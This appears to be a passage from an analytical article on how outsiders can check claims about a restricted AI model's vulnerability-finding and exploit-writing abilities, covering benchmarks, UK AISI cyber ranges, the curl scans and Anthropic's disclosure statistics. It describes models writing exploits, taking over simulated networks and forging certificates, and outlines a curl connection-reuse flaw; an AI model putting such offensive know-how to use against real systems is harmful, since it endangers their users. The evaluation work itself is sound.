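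Anthropic's update, published ten days after Ziegler's post, quoted him on the "significant step up over all existing models" and the "absolutely unprecedented precision" per token. It left out the result on cost and a test in which models judged whether a script was safe to run on a live site. In that test, Mythos was right 77.8 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 was right 81.2 percent of the time. The quotations are accurate, but a buyer who read only Anthropic's summary would get a more favorable view of the model than XBOW's customers do.

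XBOW's interests also affect how to read its results. Ziegler found that taking away access to the live site hurt performance more than taking away the source code, even for flaws that were visible in the code. This finding is useful, but it also matches XBOW's sales pitch. The firm also benefits from the conclusion that customers should use several models, because it offers them through one product. Still, its post shows that at least one invited tester could publish an unfavourable result. About two months after Anthropic's invitation, Ziegler wrote that XBOW could "finally" share its work, which suggests XBOW had not been free to choose the date.

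### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Two academic benchmarks from May each tested several models on a fixed set of tasks. Both measure how well a model writes exploits for known flaws, so a model could do well on either without being any good at finding new ones.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 old bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model gets the vulnerable code, a short description and the patch that fixed the bug. The benchmark measures its progress through 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty line to running code of the attacker's choice, and software checks each one. To test whether an exploit can read protected memory, for instance, the grader hides a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. It then repeats the test with a different memory layout so that a memorised address will not work.

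Each model had three attempts per bug and up to 300 turns per attempt. In the main comparison, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs, and none of the eight public models achieved it on any. GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on one bug when it ran in OpenAI's command-line tool.

Lee and Brumley also measured the effect of the harness by adding reminders during the run. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 reached the middle of the ladder on 22 bugs instead of 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8. A change this small could reverse the order of two public models, but it could not plausibly explain the gap between 18 and zero. Cost is unlikely to explain the gap either. Mythos cost about $204 per attempt and GPT-5.5 about $51, but the public models often stalled before spending their full budget.

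Lee and Brumley both work for Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works for the security company Bugcrowd. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic ran all the Claude models, including Mythos, and sent the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them. This was close to a delegated run, except that the recipients got much more than a finished report. Lee and Brumley released transcripts only for the publicly available models, so the public did not get the Mythos transcripts.

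*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is larger and more varied, with 898 tasks drawn from ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Each model had one two-hour attempt at each task, with standard defences switched off. Mythos succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120, although GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to Mythos's 12. When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos still solved 45 and GPT-5.5 solved 21.

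ExploitGym's team includes staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although its academic members designed the benchmark. Anthropic ran the Mythos trials here too, and they differed from the other trials in two ways.

First, Mythos had an extra file of instructions. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues mentioned the file. The published scores don't show how much the file helped.

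The second difference is in the judging. A run counted as a success only if the model had used the intended flaw. For most models, two AI judges decided this, one built on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude, and humans settled disagreements. For Anthropic's runs, Claude was the only judge. When its judgments were compared with those of human experts on 58 runs, Claude had made two mistakes, both times accepting an attack that had used a different flaw. The experts had rejected 28 of those runs, so Claude accepted about 7 percent of the attacks it should have rejected. If it made mistakes at the same rate with Mythos, about five of the 157 successes would be wrong. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it is much smaller than the 37-task lead over GPT-5.5.

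Someone without special access could not repeat even the GPT-5.5 half of this comparison. Wang and colleagues used approved accounts with the safety filters off. When they turned OpenAI's standard filters back on and used the default prompt, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, including these two, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a large advance in writing exploits. Epoch AI was less sure about finding vulnerabilities, because it knew of no public benchmark for that skill still hard enough to separate the best models.

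The exploitation results also may not hold for all types of software. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*, one of the people who measured exploits on Chrome warns that results might differ for web applications.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Unlike the partners, the UK AI Security Institute has no security product to sell and no code of its own to repair. It depends on developers for access, but it designs its own tests and runs them on models from several companies. Developers have given it models before release, including versions with safeguards switched off.

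What a test measures depends on whether the model's safeguards are on. With the safeguards off, the institute measures what the model can do, which matters if someone steals it or gets around its protections. Tests with the safeguards on, such as the institute's attempt to break through Fable 5's, measure how much of that ability an ordinary user could reach.

The institute tests network attacks on simulated networks it calls cyber ranges. Each range has several machines, each with weaknesses that an attacker has to exploit in sequence. The model starts inside the network with an objective and has to find the whole route on its own. On a range with 32 steps, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer checkpoint (a snapshot from training) did so in 6 of 10. On a second range, called Cooling Tower, the version that Glasswing partners received succeeded in 3 of 10 runs,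 according to Epoch AI, and every other model failed all ten.

If Anthropic had instead announced that Mythos once took over a simulated network, readers would not know whether it had tried twice or two hundred times. A rate of 3 in 10 includes the failures and lets readers estimate how persistent an attacker would need to be. If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of success, five attempts have an 83 percent chance of producing at least one success. Readers also need to know how a test combines its attempts. ExploitBench counts a capability if any of three attempts achieves it, so a model with the same 30 percent chance on each independent attempt would pass 66 percent of the time.

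Ten runs are still very few, so a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent (95 percent confidence interval). The newer checkpoint may well be better, but the improvement from 3 to 6 does not establish this on its own, since two checkpoints with the same true success rate of 45 percent would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time.

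Part of the public disagreement about Mythos also arose because there were several checkpoints. Epoch AI found that an early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version released to partners in April was much stronger. People who saw little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 were sometimes citing tests of the early version. Mozilla said that it had used an early version, and XBOW received its invitation around March, before the April release, but neither company identified the exact checkpoint. Their results may therefore not describe the model that later partners used.

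### Replication with public models

People without access to Mythos can still test whether other models find the same flaws. In April the security company AISLE tried this by giving public models code containing vulnerabilities Anthropic had already described. Schneier and Lie wrote that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's examples with smaller and cheaper models. Epoch AI described the result more narrowly, saying AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws.

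Recognising a flaw in an isolated extract is much easier than finding it in a whole program, because whoever chose the few relevant lines has already done most of the search. Some flaws also have no obvious extract. Mozilla published a 15-year-old Firefox bug that appears only when rare conditions in distant parts of the browser coincide, and a person would have to understand the bug already to know which pieces of code to extract.

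A test that uses only flawed code also cannot show how often a model raises false alarms. If a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that flags every flawed function and 5 percent of the sound ones will raise about 510 alarms, 500 of them false. Tested on only the ten flawed functions, the same model would get a perfect score. Schneier and Lie cite research on similar models that caught nearly every real bug but also reported convincing vulnerabilities in code that had already been fixed. A replication should therefore include the patched version of each extract, to check whether the model wrongly flags it.

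Supporters of the replication reasonably reply that the partners did not hand Mythos a whole program either. Mozilla gave each job a single file. Cloudflare found that asking for vulnerabilities in an entire repository leads to an unfocused search, and that specifying a function and a type of attack worked better. If ordinary software can divide up the code, a cheap model can examine every piece, and Epoch AI notes that this kind of search is easy to spread across many machines. Cloudflare's experience partly supports this argument, because other models in its harness found many of the same bugs without anyone pointing them to the answer.

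The reply works better for finding candidate bugs than for confirming them. If a cheap model flags the right function along with 500 wrong ones, someone else still has to work out which one is right. In earlier years, Mozilla tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on risky code and found that false positives made them impractical at scale. Its current system avoids that problem by having the model build a test that triggers the bug. The public models were weakest at producing working exploits, a harder kind of proof, both in Cloudflare's harness and on ExploitBench.

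A fairer replication would start with the complete code from before the fixes and give each model the same harness and the same amount of money. It would then count the flaws each model found and the false alarms that people had to reject. Outsiders can already run this test with public models on open-source programs, but only someone with access can run it with the restricted ones.

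## The curl scan, a test run by someone else

curl would suit a controlled comparison of models, because its code is public and the project documents every vulnerability it confirms. In May 2026, however, Stenberg got a single report from a run he had not seen.

### From an offer of access to a report

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, published on 11 May, Stenberg wrote that representatives of Alpha-Omega had offered him access to Mythos as curl's lead developer. He signed a contract, but for weeks he heard only that a hiccup had delayed his access. Eventually he was offered a different arrangement, in which someone who already had access would run the model on curl and send him the results.

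Stenberg accepted, and wrote that the distinction wasn't that important to him, since he wouldn't have had much time to experiment with prompts anyway and wanted a proper first scan. This makes sense for a maintainer who wants to fix bugs, because a good bug report is equally useful whoever ran the scan. Who ran it matters more when people use the report to judge the model, as Stenberg did five days after receiving it.

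Stenberg deliberately did not say who had run the scan, and published accounts soon disagreed. The German technology outlet heise, in *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, described the operator as a third party. Walker (2026), in *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test*, wrote that Anthropic had used its own scanner. Stenberg's post gave some support to both accounts, because he thanked Anthropic and Alpha-Omega for the model, the tools and the scan, and separately thanked the individual who did it.

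The project named the reporter on 24 June, when it published its advisory on the one flaw it had confirmed. curl's *CVE-2026-8286* (2026) credits the report to "Andrew Nesbitt (powered by Mythos)". The credit does not show whether Nesbitt also ran the model or who built the harness.

### Five confirmed vulnerabilities become one

The report reached curl on 6 May. It put the analysed code at 178,000 lines and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg found the word "confirmed" amusing, since the AI had confirmed them by itself. His security team spent several hours on the five and accepted one. Three were false positives, because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation for programmers already mentions, and the team considered the other an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw barely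 any false positives among these, and the developers began fixing the ones they agreed with.

He had expected a much longer list. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing" and said he saw no evidence that "this setup" found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had. He also said that he could speak only about one source code repository, and that the model might be much better on others.

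The flaw that survived concerns STARTTLS, which switches a connection from unencrypted to encrypted after it has started. curl keeps connections open after a transfer finishes so that later transfers can reuse them. Suppose a program fetches mail from a server with certificate checks turned off, and an attacker on the network intercepts the connection. The program then starts a second transfer to the same server with the checks turned on. curl could reuse the first connection without comparing the two transfers' security settings, so the second transfer would go through the attacker and its checks would never run.

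curl rated this flaw low. The scan report had estimated low to medium, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8286* calls it "Important", so even a flaw that everyone accepts can be serious or minor depending on who rates it.

The scan report had also recommended disclosing this flaw last of the five. It put first a claim that curl could let one user operate under another user's identity over SSH, a protocol for secure logins. The run had demonstrated this on a test server that accepted only Alice's key, where a transfer using Bob's key succeeded because curl reused Alice's connection. The run had not demonstrated the flaw that curl's maintainers accepted, and the evidence for it came from reading the source code. A demonstration can prove that software behaves in a certain way, but the maintainers still have to decide whether that behaviour breaks a promise they made to users.

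### What the published report contains

Until July, readers outside the project had only Stenberg's summary and a few excerpts. On 2 July he added a link to the full text, which he had posted on GitHub under his username, bagder (2026), in *mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06*. It is a long and fairly detailed review log, and it describes the search in three phases:

- The run went through curl file by file, looking mainly for memory errors, and found no vulnerabilities of that type. It concentrated on recently changed code and rarely used protocols, where it expected fewer people to have looked.
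- It sorted curl's 188 earlier CVEs into eight types of mistake and searched the whole codebase for the same patterns elsewhere. This produced three of the five main findings, including the STARTTLS flaw.
- It extended the methods that had worked and ran some experiments. In one, it built curl with five different encryption libraries and tested how each version handled seven odd certificates.

The log also sets out a standard for what counts as a finding. The run had to trace the dangerous data back to an outside source, check that no earlier code blocked it, confirm that a normal build of curl could reach the faulty line, and state the consequence concretely. This list is sensible, but it doesn't include checking whether the curl project already knows about the behaviour and has documented it. For one of the five findings, the log even records that curl's manual pages restrict the relevant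 option to certain encryption libraries. That was probably one of the three findings that curl's team rejected because of the documentation.

The report is much less informative about how the operator produced it.

| Record | What the published report contains |
|---|---|
| Code tested | The exact version, with links to the relevant lines |
| Model version | No version; the text mentions only "LLM subagents", and the name Mythos comes from the title of Stenberg's post |
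| Prompts | An outline of the approach and a checklist of tasks, but no prompts |
| Number of attempts | One session, dated 6 May; nothing on whether there were others |
| Budget | Nothing on tokens or cost |
| Rejected candidates | Four with reasons, all from one file, and several items moved to less serious categories |
| Transcript | A summary of the work on each area, without the model's outputs or tool calls |
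| Human involvement | The phrase "hand-driven analysis", without an explanation of who did what |

The last row matters most for Anthropic's claim that Mythos finds flaws without human steering. According to the log, subagents (copies of a model that work on separate tasks in parallel) read the files, and the "main session" then checked every candidate against the source code. "Hand-driven" could mean that a person chose the targets and did the checking, or it could be the model's own description of working without conventional scanning software. One decision in the log is explained under the heading "Why I'm not reporting this", but it is unclear from the text whether "I" is a person or the model.

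A person or the model also edited the log before it reached curl. According to notes in the log, one item was removed from the security findings "after review" and the findings were renumbered. Two of the five findings concern the same function. The log includes a recommendation to file them together to avoid inflating the count, but the total in its summary is still five. An auditor would need the earlier versions to know what else changed.

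The full text also shows that the scan was less thorough than the May summary suggested. Stenberg had written that it covered 178,000 lines, but according to the log, it read about 64,000 of them (36 percent) line by line. It covered the rest by searching for patterns and following particular settings through the code. It also skipped a full run of curl's fuzzing tests, which feed a program large amounts of malformed input, because building them would have taken several hours.

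### What a short list can mean

The number of real flaws in a report depends on how many the code contains, how much of the code the run examines closely, how often the model recognises a flaw in the code it examines, and how often a recognised flaw is included in the final list. If curl had 20 flaws that a model could find, a strong model that examined 36 percent of the code, recognised 90 percent of the flaws there and reported 30 percent of those would produce about two findings on average. A weak model that examined 90 percent of the code, recognised 12 percent of the flaws there and reported 90 percent of those would also produce about two. A reader who sees only the final list cannot tell these two models apart. The 36 percent comes from the log, and the other figures are invented.

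The number of flaws found in a run also depends on luck. If a setup finds three flaws per run on average, and each find is independent of the others, it will find one or none in about a fifth of its runs.

*On curl and Mythos* (anderegg.ca, 2026), a blog post from the same day as Stenberg's, objected that the curl team never had direct access and that an unnamed party had run the scan. Anderegg thought it "wild" that such an important project had not received the access it was promised, and worried that access to these tools might be uneven. He added that earlier models might already have found the easy flaws, and that another run might find more because language models' output varies between runs. Even so, he thought it more likely that Mythos was only slightly better than existing models. The scan supports his conclusion no more than it supports Stenberg's, since both depend on the same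 single run.

**Much-audited code.** curl's developers had merged 200 to 300 fixes prompted by AI tools in the previous eight to ten months. The main tools were OpenAI's Codex Security and those made by the security companies AISLE and ZeroPath. Probably a dozen or more of the problems they found became CVEs. Stenberg acknowledged that these tools had more and easier bugs to find because they came first.

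But curl still had many flaws. *curl up 2026 summary* mentions that in late May, about halfway through the release cycle, twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. When curl 8.21.0 came out on 24 June, Stenberg (2026) announced eighteen, four of them of medium severity. In *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, Paganini (2026) described them as eighteen additional issues that others had found after the Mythos scan, but they include the STARTTLS flaw, so the correct number is at most seventeen.

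At least some of the others were in the code that Mythos scanned. Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (26 June 2026) traces one, CVE-2026-8932, to a release from March 2001. curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026), reported in August, is a memory error in the handling of HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol. It affects every release from 7.44.0 to 8.21.0, so it was there before and after the scan. curl's *CVE-2026-8458* (2026) concerns a connection that curl wrongly reuses, a type of mistake the run had specifically searched for. A researcher reported it two days after the scan.

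The scan therefore missed real flaws, so a shortage of flaws cannot fully explain its short list. Mythos may still be no worse than the people and tools that found the missed flaws, because many researchers were searching curl at the time and the public sees only their successes. Running the same setup on an older version of curl with many known flaws would show how many it finds when there are plenty. The flaws would have to be recent, because the model might remember published fixes from its training.

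**A modest harness or budget.** The log shows a single session in which the model read about a third of the code closely. With an early version of its own scanning system, Cloudflare found that one run caught only about half the bugs that several runs caught together, and that these tended to be the simpler ones. If the same was true of the curl scan, a few more runs could have changed the result considerably. The harness configuration, the token count and the number of runs are missing from the record. With those, someone with access to the model could repeat the scan several times. If the later runs kept finding new flaws, the original budget was too small to judge much about the model from one scan.

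Stenberg saw so few false positives among the twenty or so bugs that he presumed the threshold for including something had been high. The log supports this, because it lists twelve items in less serious categories besides the five main findings. These include bugs that need a malicious command line and cases where two encryption libraries accept certificates that the others reject. An operator who wanted an impressive count of vulnerabilities could have included many of these twelve.

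A complete list of rejected candidates would show whether the model had noticed the flaws that others reported later. For CVE-2026-8932, the log contains a partial answer. curl's *CVE-2026-8932* (2026) explains that curl failed to compare some client certificate settings, particularly those for the private key, before it reused a connection. The scan had checked these private-key settings but treated them as covered by the comparison of the certificate itself. It seems to have examined the right settings and wrongly dismissed the problem. If so, a larger budget or a looser threshold might not have helped. The log also marks curl's main HTTP/2 file as clean, although curl had at least one memory error in its HTTP/2 handling at the time. These two entries are better evidence of weakness than the short list is, but they don't show whether another model would have done better.

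Stenberg's own explanation was that Mythos had no real advantage over earlier tools. Walker, writing for ZeroPath, went further and argued that the harness matters more than the model. He contrasted Mythos's one confirmed vulnerability, which was low-severity, with the nearly 170 fixes that followed the researcher Joshua Rogers's work with ZeroPath. ZeroPath sells a competing scanner, and the comparison is unfair. Rogers had also used other AI scanners, and he worked on curl before the project had made those fixes. Walker also compared fixes of all kinds with a single vulnerability, leaving out the twenty or so other bugs in the Mythos report.

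AISLE's results are harder to dismiss, because the company found six of the eighteen vulnerabilities in the June release. By the autumn, however, its engineers had worked on curl for about a year and accounted for thirty-five published CVEs. Their record shows what a sustained effort can find, so comparing it with one session would be unfair.

Testing this explanation would require a controlled comparison of several models on curl. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, did something close to this on other code. *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how the foundation ran its own scanning process and its Project Glasswing scans on the same repositories to learn what each was good at. Before the scans, 75 of its project committees wrote down what their software trusts and which problems are out of scope. The curl scan used curl's vulnerability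 policy to exclude some bugs, but a fuller description from the maintainers might have prevented some of the three false positives.

These explanations can all be partly true. The published report most strongly supports a limited budget and a strict threshold, and the two mistaken entries suggest that the model or the harness was also at fault. Readers can't use the report to compare Mythos with another model.

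### The OSS-Scanner results of November 2026

Six months later, curl received findings from another test it had not run. Anthropic's OSS Scanner service runs on the company's own machines and periodically checks important open-source projects for security problems. A curl maintainer applied to join at the end of October, and on 5 November the project received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities. Stenberg notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic does not seem to say officially which model the service uses or how often it scans.

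Anthropic's analysis had rated one of the 45 claims medium and the other 44 low. curl's maintainers reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The claim that was completely wrong reported a vulnerability in correct curl code. Its suggested patch would have replaced that code and introduced the vulnerability. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not yet analysed when Stenberg wrote about the results.

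curl confirmed one claim in five in May and about one in nine in November, which might suggest that Anthropic's tools had become less accurate. The samples are too small to support this. For May, the 95 percent Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works reasonably well for small samples, runs from about 4 to 62 percent. For November it runs from about 5 to 23.5 percent. The whole November range lies inside the May one, so the two results are compatible with the same underlying rate. Both ranges would be wider still if they took into account that some claims are related, like the two in May about the same function.

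curl had also changed its standard between the two reports. Overwhelmed by the number of submissions, the project had begun to require more before it would call something a low-severity vulnerability, and to treat unlikely or far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. If the old standard had let through just five more of the 36 bugs, the November rate would have been 22 percent, slightly higher than in May. Stenberg took the change into account when he called the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to describe bugs as vulnerabilities.

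The comparison also depends on what counts as a success. In November, 41 of the 45 claims pointed to something that needed fixing, compared with two of the five in May. By this measure the later scan did much better, but part of the difference may come from how curl classified behaviour that its documentation already covered.

Outsiders can examine curl's side of the November test much more closely than they could in May. Since 26 October, the project has handled all low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so anyone can read the 45 claims and the verdict on each, and dispute the verdicts. Anthropic also supplied code to reproduce each finding. The run itself is less open than the May scan, for which readers at least have a log.

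None of the November findings was serious, but in September an Anthropic employee, Luna Tong, had used OSS Scanner to find one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time. It was a memory error in HTTP/2 uploads that could let a malicious server run code on the victim's machine, though only under conditions the curl project considered extremely difficult to meet. The project rated its severity high and shortened the release cycle by two weeks to get the fix out. Stenberg presumed that Anthropic's AI models were involved, but did not say which ones or how much of the work Tong did herself.

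## What can be checked from the findings alone

curl's maintainers could judge the 45 claims of November without knowing which model had produced them, because each claim came with code that reproduced the problem. Outsiders who want to check a restricted model often have to work in the same way, from the findings and the program's source code.

### How outsiders confirm a flaw

A reproducer is a file or short program that triggers a fault. To check a reported memory error, an engineer can build the affected version of the program with a tool that stops it as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't, then run it with the reproducer. If the program stops where the report predicts, the fault exists. Anybody with the same version can repeat the test.

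Many logic errors never cause a crash, so the reproducer has to demonstrate some other consequence. Anthropic gave an example from wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit that forged certificates, which would let an attacker host a convincing copy of a bank's website. An engineer can check this by testing whether the library accepts a forged certificate.

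The maintainers then decide whether the behaviour is a vulnerability. If they release a patch, an auditor can run the reproducer on the versions before and after it to see whether the patch removed the fault. A public advisory records the judgement of the maintainers, who have no reason to favour the model's developer.

Patches are imperfect evidence of vulnerabilities because maintainers also patch ordinary bugs and leave some real vulnerabilities unpatched. Anthropic uses Claude to search for fixes released without an advisory, so part of its patch count depends on its own model. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found 18 published cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it to them (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

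### What a confirmed flaw leaves open

Google had access to Mythos when the number of flaws detected in Chrome rose sharply, but SecurityWeek reported that it was unclear whether Mythos, Google's own AI tools or both had caused the increase. The cause cannot be determined from the fixes alone.

Anthropic's public statistics have also become less specific about which models produced the findings. In May, its dashboard of open-source findings covered only Mythos Preview. By November, the totals also included other Mythos-class models and other Claude models, without a breakdown (Anthropic, 2026). When Anthropic publishes a finding, it releases a structured record of the project, the location of the fault, the dates, the severity ratings and the steps to reproduce it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents of these records, which have no field for the model, the prompts,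 the cost or any human help.

Findings also don't show how many flaws a model missed. Later discoveries can set a minimum for that number, as they did for the May scan of curl. Stenberg (2026) announced another batch for October in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, but an auditor would have to check which of those flaws were already in the code in May before counting them as missed.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap between two searches. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the flaws that the first team found. If its 30 flaws are also a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 120. This assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. AI models probably break both assumptions by finding the same easy flaws, which increases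 the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

### Anthropic's figures of 22 May

Anthropic wrote in its May update that Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found an estimated 23,019 vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. These were candidates, which Anthropic defines as every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced before any triage.

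Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 serious candidates, with these results:

| Verdict | Findings | Share of those assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

The first two rows add up to the 1,587 real findings, or 90.6 percent, that Anthropic reported. Anthropic then projected that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, even if it found nothing more. The calculation is 6,202 × 1,094 / 1,752, or about 3,873.

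This assumes that the 4,450 unassessed findings resembled the 1,752 that reviewers assessed. If Anthropic had picked the 1,752 at random, the sampling error would be about two percentage points either way, or roughly 120 vulnerabilities. But Anthropic gave priority to findings that Claude rated high or critical, and did not explain how it chose among those. If reviewers started with the clearest reproducers, a smaller share of the remaining findings would probably be confirmed. If that share were half as large, the total would be about 2,480.

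Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's April claim of thousands of severe vulnerabilities relied on 198 manually reviewed reports, in which contractors had agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating about 90 percent of the time. Among the serious candidates assessed by May, exact agreement was at most 62.4 percent, because reviewers rejected or downgraded the rest. The April sample may have had a different mix of severities, but extrapolating from it to the larger group was too optimistic.

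Much less is known about the candidates that Claude rated medium or low. The May version of the dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) published with the update, lists 1,900 reviewed findings of all severities and a true-positive rate of 90.8 percent. Of those reviews, 1,752 covered more serious candidates, which leaves about 150 for the 16,817 less serious ones. Help Net Security calculated in *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 candidates.

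Six security firms did most of the reviewing, and Anthropic did a small part itself. Anthropic engaged the firms and presumably pays them, but its dashboard doesn't include the terms. It would help to know whether a firm earns more when it confirms a finding, and whether it sees Claude's rating before choosing its own. A firm that wants more work from Anthropic may be reluctant to reject its findings. But the firms also help notify maintainers, who would soon notice a series of bad reports.

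Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the firm decides the bug is real. The count includes bugs that somebody had already reported and "won't fix" findings, which maintainers are unlikely to address because, for example, the bug allows a kind of attack they don't try to prevent. Anthropic says it has to rely on the firms for this figure because it learns what maintainers think only after they receive a report. It acknowledges that a firm can accept a false finding or reject a real one, and calls the number of patches a more reliable but slow measure of impact.

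Some of the May figures had even less outside checking. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers. It had sent 175 of these without review, at the maintainers' request, and used Claude's own severity ratings for them. About a third of the total therefore depended on the judgement of the model whose performance the figure was meant to describe.

### The disclosure ledger

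Anthropic launched a public ledger with the dashboard. Each entry at first shows only a date and a cryptographic fingerprint of the finding. Once Anthropic has sent the report, the entry also shows its status and severity ratings, but the project and type of bug stay hidden until the disclosure window closes. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, warns that "disclosed" on the dashboard means reported to maintainers, not made public.

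In its first weeks, the ledger contained little that outsiders could check. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity counted 27 fixed findings in June, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories. He also found ten entries that Anthropic had not yet revealed even though their 90-day deadline had passed. He repeated his count in September, after a large update, and again in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The table combines his counts of the ledger with Anthropic's totals.

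| | September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| True-positive rate among reviewed findings | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |
| Ledger entries | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Entries marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Entries withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Entries marked duplicate | 2 | 1,654 |

VulnCheck's November post also gives 1,670 duplicates in one place, but only 1,654 fits the total of 7,349. As a vendor, VulnCheck benefits if customers distrust a developer's figures and buy independent data. Its counts are still useful because anyone can reproduce them from the public ledger.

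VulnCheck concluded that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months and fixed just 15 more. The number of findings is right, but 15 is only the increase in ledger entries marked fixed. The dashboard's patch count rose by 208 over the same period. VulnCheck's own list of 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic is also about twice as long as the ledger's list of fixes.

Some mismatch is inevitable because the lists count different things. One wolfSSL finding has two CVE numbers, while a single advisory for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP covers three findings. Anthropic's policy of waiting 45 days after a patch before publishing full details could explain part of the gap in fixes, but not all of it. The dashboard already showed 421 patches in early September, more than 45 days before the November update, when the ledger had only 217 entries marked fixed. Either Anthropic often waited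 longer than its policy suggests, or it had not kept the ledger up to date.

### Withdrawals and the true-positive rate

In September, Garrity argued that Anthropic's 91.4 percent true-positive rate was questionable because the ledger had 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries and 202 fixed ones. Those counts do not refute the rate, because more than four fifths of the entries were still pending. Anthropic can withdraw a bad report in a day, whereas a fix requires a maintainer to write, test and release a patch. If Anthropic sent 1,000 reports and 914 were real, after a month it might have withdrawn all 86 false ones while maintainers had fixed only 70 of the others. Withdrawals would then exceed fixes even though the true-positive rate was 91.4 percent.

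The ledger also includes many findings that the rate does not cover. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them directly, without a firm's check. The rate is calculated from the firms' verdicts, so a false report among those 3,225 would not affect it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) did not make this distinction when it described all 5,276 entries that were neither withdrawn nor duplicates as validated.

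Not every withdrawn entry is a false positive. Anthropic also withdraws entries for flaws that were already known, which its definition counts as true positives, and entries whose findings get a new fingerprint because someone edited the details. Such an edit is not evidence of whether the finding was accurate.

Withdrawals would lower the rate if a firm had confirmed the finding and a maintainer then showed that it was wrong. In the extreme case where all 419 withdrawals by November were of this type and the firms' 6,009 confirmations still included them, only 5,590 of the 6,376 reviewed findings would be valid, or 87.7 percent instead of 94.2. The true figure could be lower still, because Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings. Outsiders cannot tell how many withdrawals were of this type, because an entry withdrawn before publication shows only its fingerprint,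 date and status. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how often maintainers rejected findings that a firm had confirmed.

In the ledger, "duplicate" means that Anthropic had recorded the same bug twice among its own findings. VulnCheck misread the 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed its reports. Many of the duplicates were probably unreviewed reports. In October, Anthropic said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, and its November total was about 1,700 lower after it removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The duplicates suggest that the headline number of candidates is too high. A projection from individual verdicts has the same weakness, because a reviewer may correctly judge two reports to be real without noticing that they describe the same bug.

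VulnCheck had better reason to suspect that the true-positive rate is not updated to reflect later outcomes. Anthropic defines the rate by what the firms decided, so a maintainer's later rejection of a finding would not necessarily change it.

### Why a firm and a maintainer reach different rates

A security firm mainly asks whether it can reproduce a bug and how much harm the bug could do. A maintainer also has to ask whether the project ever promised to prevent that harm, whether someone has already reported the bug, and whether an attacker could reach it in normal use.

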